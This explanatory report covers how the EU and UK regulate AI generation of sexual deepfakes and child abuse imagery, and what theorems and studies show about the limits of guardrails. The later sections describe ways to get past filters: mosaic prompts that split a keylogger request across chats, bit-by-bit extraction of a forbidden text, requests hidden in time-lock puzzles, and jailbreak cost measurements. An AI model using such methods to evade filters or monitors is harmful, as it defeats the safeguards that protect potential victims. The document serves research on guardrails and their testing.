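The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their services create, and X has published three annual reports. According to Vergnolle, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" in one report but concludes that its controls manage the risk, and rates the material's spread as "low risk". None of the three reports mentions Grok. Vergnolle also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a legal complaint alleging that xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". How a company's safeguards compare with industry practice also matters under the new European law.

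### When the test itself is a crime

Every successful red-team attack on a guardrail against child sexual abuse imagery creates an illegal image, and the law generally makes no exception for a tester's good intentions. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that criminal liability under UK law at the time kept developers from doing this safety testing. As a result, according to a UK government policy paper, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or verify that a repair has worked.

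Developers can test some parts of the system separately. They can run a request filter with the image generator disconnected, try a nudity detector on lawful pictures of adults, and an age detector on ordinary photographs of children. But good results on each part don't show how the whole system behaves, because a generator may combine things it learned separately. Testing for sexual images of adults is easier, since volunteers can agree to the use of their photographs.

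In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child protection charities, check AI systems for this weakness. The bill already allowed a minister to authorise testing to investigate image generators designed for child abuse. The new clause would also allow regulations to give authorised people a defence to the relevant criminal offences.

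The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF. The 25 August version of the Act's official text, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), marks the section on child abuse image generators as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the testing defence as a delegated power to permit relevant organisations to possess such generators for purposes such as testing, so the Act itself doesn't authorise any particular tester. A company that started testing before the regulations and permission were in place could still be committing a crime.

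### Whom the European ban binds

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two practices to those prohibited by the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

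The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 included neither ban. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that the Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament included an equivalent. Lawmakers had been pushing for such a ban since the Grok controversy, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

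The law applies to providers, which put AI systems on the market or into service, and deployers, which use them. The system's purpose determines whether preventive measures affect liability.

| Who | What the law prohibits | Do effective safeguards prevent liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system intended to make the banned material | Offering the system at all | No |
| Provider of any other system | Offering it if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and adequate safeguards are missing | Yes |
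| Deployer | Using any system for the purpose of making such material | No, and it makes no difference whether the provider's safeguards were good or bad |

The law bans apps designed to undress people and requires general image tools such as Grok to have guardrails that work. Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who led the bill through Parliament, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, but that description fits only the first rule.

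The ban covers few individual users, because someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer under the AI Act. A private person who makes a sexual deepfake of a neighbour may still be breaking criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The regulation's introductory text gives examples of measures a provider could take, including both changes to the model and guardrails around it. The examples are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, classifying and filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The provider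 must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The binding article is worded more strictly, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. This can hardly mean that a single failure breaks the law, since no general guardrail is free of error, but neither passage specifies how many failures are acceptable. If a guardrail had stopped 99% of the images that CCDH classed as sexualised, about 30,000 would still have got through. A regulator could reasonably treat that as a great improvement or as a continuing failure.

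The regulation also has no list of acceptable evidence. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider would need test results, such as how often known ways around the guardrail work on the complete product before and after a repair. Records of reported misuse and the provider's response times would be relevant to the duty to correct misuse. Comparisons with competitors would help show the state of the art, and because that changes, safeguards that are adequate this year may not be next year. Limiting a feature to paying users would probably count for little by itself, although restrictions on use are among the examples.

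The introductory text mentions red-teaming and evaluation as legitimate uses that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent. But the article itself makes an exception only where national law provides a "without right" defence, which recognises that some people are entitled to do what would otherwise be a crime. In a country whose law doesn't clearly protect testers, a provider may have to show that its guardrail works without being able to test it lawfully on the worst material.

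A company that releases an open image model for download can't fix the copies people already have, whereas one that runs its tool through a website can watch for abuse and update its filters. Under the regulation, which corrections are reasonable therefore depends partly on how the system is distributed. It also matters whether someone could get the banned material without "significant technical modification", so a provider whose filter anyone could switch off with a simple setting would be in a weak position.

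The Commission has published draft guidelines on applying the bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Until the guidelines are final, providers have to judge for themselves what is adequate.

### Lawful images and over-blocking

The ban doesn't cover images of people who aren't identifiable, art that doesn't realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, or medical images and clothing try-on tools used with consent. Improving the contrast of an existing nude photograph is also allowed, because it doesn't expose more of the person. The European Union justifies the ban's limits on free expression partly on the grounds that they are narrow.

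The narrow definition also excludes some of what happened on X. The ban doesn't cover a realistic picture of an adult woman in a bikini if it shows no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, even if a stranger made it from her photograph to humiliate her. CCDH's count of sexualised images therefore doesn't measure how many the new law would have prohibited. A developer that wants to prevent that kind of humiliation needs a stricter guardrail than the ban requires.

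Even so, the ban may lead companies to block more lawful material than lawmakers intended. A classifier can detect a naked body but not whether the person consented. A provider that lets too much through risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while the ban sets no penalty for refusing a lawful image. The safest response is to block doubtful images too, which would also stop artists, medical illustrators and adults editing pictures of themselves.

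For systems intended to make intimate images, the regulation suggests a way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. This could let providers serve lawful users instead of refusing all such requests, but providers would then hold proof of identity alongside intimate pictures, and a leak of those records would itself do serious harm.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, says lawmakers rushed the new prohibitions and used the wrong process, because the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. Much now depends on words like "adequate", and more time might have produced a clearer standard.

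### Enforcement so far

Several countries banned Grok during the controversy, according to AFP. In January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the DSA. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) says the investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying them. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treats the outcome as pending. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March Le Monde report that she cites.

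The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restricted access for researchers, not for Grok's images. In July 2026, it accepted X's proposed remedies for those violations, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the new ban. Before it took effect, one national regulator said that the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The Commission can enforce the AI Act for AI systems embedded in very large platforms. But under the regulation, an examination of such a system starts with the platform's own DSA risk assessments, safeguards and audits. X's risk assessments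 left Grok out, so the Commission would have to look beyond them.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only vigorous enforcement of its existing rules. Her objection is strong for Grok, which the DSA already covered as part of X. It is weaker for standalone nudification apps, which may fall outside the DSA, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out. On the ban's first day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks. The problem also exists on X apart from Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post that invited users to see people they know without clothes, and says X blocked research into the problem by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

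## What proofs and systematic tests show about the limits of guardrails

Nearly all the guardrails described so far make mistakes, and developers have often reduced the number by retraining a classifier or adding a layer. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report from November 2026, Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long ask whether such work could ever eliminate mistakes. They conclude that a perfect guardrail is possible for only some of the rules a guardrail might enforce.

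### When a perfect guard can exist

In the theorem, a perfect guard is a program that always reaches a verdict, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one. The difficulty lies in doing both, since a guard could stop all forbidden outputs by blocking everything, or pass all permitted ones by blocking nothing. By the theorem, if a model can produce any finite string of text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given string breaks the policy.

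For one half of the proof, an algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect guard, which reads a prompt and an output and gives a verdict. To find out whether a particular string breaks the policy, they can run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible set of random choices, until it produces that string. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. They then give the guard the prompt and the string, and its verdict is correct by assumption. The search and the guard together therefore form an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, neither does the perfect guard.

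A guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect. Using a stronger language model as the guard doesn't change this, since a language model is also a program.

A rule against any string in card-number format, such as four groups of four digits, is decidable because a short program can check for the pattern in one pass through the text. The program enforces the rule as written perfectly, but it blocks an order number in the same format and allows a card number spelled out in words. Neither result is an error under the rule, which covers only the format.

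Suppose the rule forbids the model to write any program that would ever delete the user's files. For any program P, we can write a second program that simulates P in isolation and then deletes the files. The second program deletes the files only if P finishes, so we could use a perfect guard to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs. For example, P could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the second program would ever delete the files.

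### What the theorem leaves open

A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely, because the theorem counts strings without considering how often a model produces them. Amer and colleagues therefore stress that it sets no minimum error rate in practice. For any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. It passes a long enough list of permitted strings and blocks everything else. But making that list requires working out which strings are permitted, which is the original problem.

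A fixed pattern of use also leaves out attackers, who look for the outputs that the guard gets wrong. If a share α of uses come from attackers, each attack succeeds with probability σ, and each success does at least λ of damage, then:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs €5,000. An attack then gets through in only one use out of 100,000, but the expected loss is €0.05 per use, or €50,000 over a million uses. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend setting a tolerated error rate in a policy, for a stated use and adversary, instead of promising that a system will never produce a given output.

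Real products also limit the length of a reply, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. With only finitely many possible replies, a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as an impossibly long list. This is little practical help, since no algorithm can construct the guard for every length limit if the policy is undecidable. But it means the theorem is better evidence against general promises of perfection than against any particular chatbot's filter.

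Checking actions instead of text often makes an exact limit possible. A guard reading a program can't always predict whether it will delete a file, but a monitor watching the program run can stop it just before the deletion. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is perfect if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one. This supports using fixed limits on agents, such as a list of approved suppliers. The proof doesn't help when the harmful action is delivering a text, because the monitor then has to judge the text.

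Blocking more isn't automatically safer. If a policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Those could include a warning or a remedy that somebody needed, though the theorem doesn't show that they do.

### Checking a region instead of sampling attacks

A red team tries attacks one at a time, so a clean result covers only those attacks. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to check a whole region of inputs at once. They use the list of numbers that a classifier computes from a text just before its final score. These numbers place each text at a point in a space, usually near similar texts, and the researchers can draw a box around the points for known toxic texts.

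The classifier's last layer multiplies each number by a learned weight wᵢ, adds a constant b and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, as Anthropic's probes do. If the box allows the i-th number to range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest total anywhere in the box is:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the score at this worst corner is above the blocking threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box, including points nobody has tested. Otherwise, it fails to block at least that corner.

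Suppose the classifier uses only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. Two toxic texts have the values (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both get a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier catches both. But the box around them includes the corner (1, 4), where the total is −2 and the score is 0.12, so a toxic text with those values would get through.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew boxes around the points representing 10,000 toxic texts, first one large box and then smaller ones around clusters. They also fitted a probability distribution to these points and calculated how much of it each classifier would block. The table gives results for two thresholds, one that balances the two kinds of error and a lower one that catches every toxic text in a small test set. For Llama,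 the two thresholds were the same.

| Classifier and threshold | Toxic texts caught, out of 100 | Harmless texts flagged, out of 100 | Hole in the boxes | Share of the toxic distribution blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 86 | 6 | Yes | 55% |
| BERT, lower | 100 | 59 | Yes | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 85 | 25 | Yes | 90% |
| GPT-2, lower | 100 | 83 | Yes | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 3 | Yes | 80% |

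The Llama classifier caught every toxic text in the ordinary test and still had holes, which supports the paper's argument that good test results are no guarantee. However, a box can contain points that no real text produces, so a hole isn't necessarily a usable attack. Kezins and colleagues answer that some of the toxic texts they used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070. Those are real failures, but they make the holes less informative, because a single box around all the texts must have a hole if the classifier misses even one. Running the classifier on the same texts would have revealed those misses.

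It is hard to rank the models by the last column. GPT-2 made the most mistakes on the ordinary test but has the highest share at the balanced threshold. BERT reaches 100% only by flagging more than half of the harmless texts.

It is unclear how far these results apply to deployed guardrails. The researchers tested only toxicity, on classifiers they had trained themselves. They checked only the last layer, so a certificate wouldn't cover how the rest of the model turns a text into numbers, and they couldn't turn a hole back into a prompt. A certificate also covers only the region it was calculated for. The single box for Llama contained 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers hadn't used to draw it, so even a box without holes would have left most toxic text uncovered. The researchers did not test Anthropic's classifiers, but Anthropic could run the same calculation on its own linear probes,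 which have the same form as the layer the researchers checked.

### Harmless answers that add up to a harmful one

A guard that judged every output perfectly could still miss a harm that comes from combining several outputs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call an attack that exploits this a mosaic prompt. In their example, someone wants a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a victim types. The person asks in separate conversations for an email inviting the recipient to download an attachment, a function that logs keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each piece has ordinary uses, and the filter never receives all three together.

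The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, although the model may supply some of that knowledge. At one extreme, an attacker could ask for a forbidden text one letter at a time, since every filter permits single letters, but someone who knows which letters to ask for already has the text. A mosaic attack on a weapons filter would therefore help a beginner less than a trained chemist who lacks a few pieces.

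In a more extreme version, the model does the splitting. If a filter permits even two different replies, such as "yes" and "no", a user can ask the model to compose a forbidden text, convert it to binary and report only whether the first digit is a 1. The user then asks about the second digit, and so on. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests. This works only if nothing blocks the instructions and the model cooperates, composes the same text every time and makes no mistakes.

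Glukhov and colleagues also argue that if a model will scramble its answer in any way the user asks, a filter that reads only the output can't rule out that a harmless-looking reply is a forbidden one in code. Without the code, the filter has to allow everything or nothing. The researchers accept that this result doesn't apply to filters that also read the prompt, and they did not consider filters that read the model's internal signals. Anthropic's input classifier addresses this problem by blocking requests to encode an answer. Reading the prompt helps less against a mosaic attack, because each prompt is harmless too.

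They conclude that a better classifier won't solve the problem and that developers should manage it as a security risk, with access controls and user monitoring. OpenAI's account reviews are one such defence, but an attacker can also spread the requests over several companies.

### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

A filter usually has much less computing time than the model it guards, because running a second model of the same size on every request would be expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit that difference, even if the filter's designer knows exactly how the attack works.

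The attack uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. One kind of puzzle starts with a number, squares it, keeps only the remainder after division by n, and repeats. With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024 (that is, 2¹⁰), and a theorem in number theory lets that person replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. If n has hundreds of digits, other people can't find its factors in a reasonable time, so they have to do the squarings one after another.

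The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and then disguises it as an ordinary prompt. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words. The attacker has one write the prompt but replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which then determine the words it chooses. The target model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from those words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

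The proof assumes that these puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals, and that the target model looks for hidden messages in its prompts. The theorem shows that there are possible models that no fast prompt filter can protect, but it doesn't show that any model on sale is one of them. An ordinary model wouldn't decode its prompt in this way unless someone told it to, and those instructions would give a filter something to detect. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived, but point out that a contrived-looking flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network let an attacker steal over $60 million in 2016.

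A second theorem covers filters on the model's answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. It matters only where harm is hard to recognise from the answer alone. The paper's example is a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. An explicit weapons recipe is easier to recognise, so the theorem matters less for the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use against weapons research.

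Ball and colleagues conclude that filters with no access to a model's internals can't make it safe. This supports using checks such as Anthropic's probes, which may detect a request after the model has decoded it, although the paper doesn't prove that they would.

### How long jailbreaks take to find

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. However, the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model for certain malicious requests differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives the times as about ten minutes for the first model, using an already public attack, and more than seven hours for the second. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes these as the times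 needed to find a universal jailbreak.

Two models are weak evidence of a general trend. Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards and found that a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance (R² = 0.097). Protection also depended on the subject. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

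In February 2026, UK AISI introduced boundary point jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but it had not completed one for Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released that model.

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The first universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In total, FAR.AI found 448 on Grok and 249 on Gemini. It found none on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200.

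Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's much larger search had found some for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then used to improve the safeguards, and FAR.AI calls its own test a minimum. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use. Researchers found in 2025 that defences that pass tests using a fixed collection of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt, so such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is.

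### Slow, costly and detectable

Developers can accept all of these limits, as OpenAI largely does, and still argue that a guardrail doesn't have to be perfect. Glukhov and colleagues similarly note that people working in computer security often have to manage problems they can't solve. On this view, a guardrail works if it makes misuse so slow, costly and detectable that most attackers give up and the company catches the rest in time.

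Delaying attackers makes them more likely to be detected. If each failed attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting the attacker's account suspended, the attacker would have an 82% chance of keeping the account through ten failed attempts (0.98¹⁰) but less than a 2% chance of keeping it through 200. Suspension matters much less to attackers who can cheaply open new accounts, and those who find a working jailbreak online may avoid suspension altogether.

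UK AISI's figures in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars test only part of this reply, because they measure the time or money needed to find a jailbreak. A fuller test would measure the time or money needed to complete a harmful task with one, using attackers who adapt and can switch to another company's model. FAR.AI's figures suggest that switching would be easy, since the cheapest model to jailbreak cost less than a hundredth as much as the failed searches on the strongest two. The cost to later attackers also matters. If a jailbreak that cost $20,000 to find still works a month after it is published, the next person can use it for almost nothing. Testers should therefore regularly replay published jailbreaks and variations on them.

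Testing detection requires a different exercise, in which an outside team would attack the live service from ordinary accounts, with the company's permission but without warning the staff who monitor it. The team would split some tasks across accounts, as in a mosaic attack, and record how far it got before anyone intervened. The company would also have to report how many innocent users the same monitoring flagged, because a system could detect every attack by flagging everyone. If the team regularly finished long tasks before anyone noticed, the claim that misuse is detectable would be false for that kind of task.
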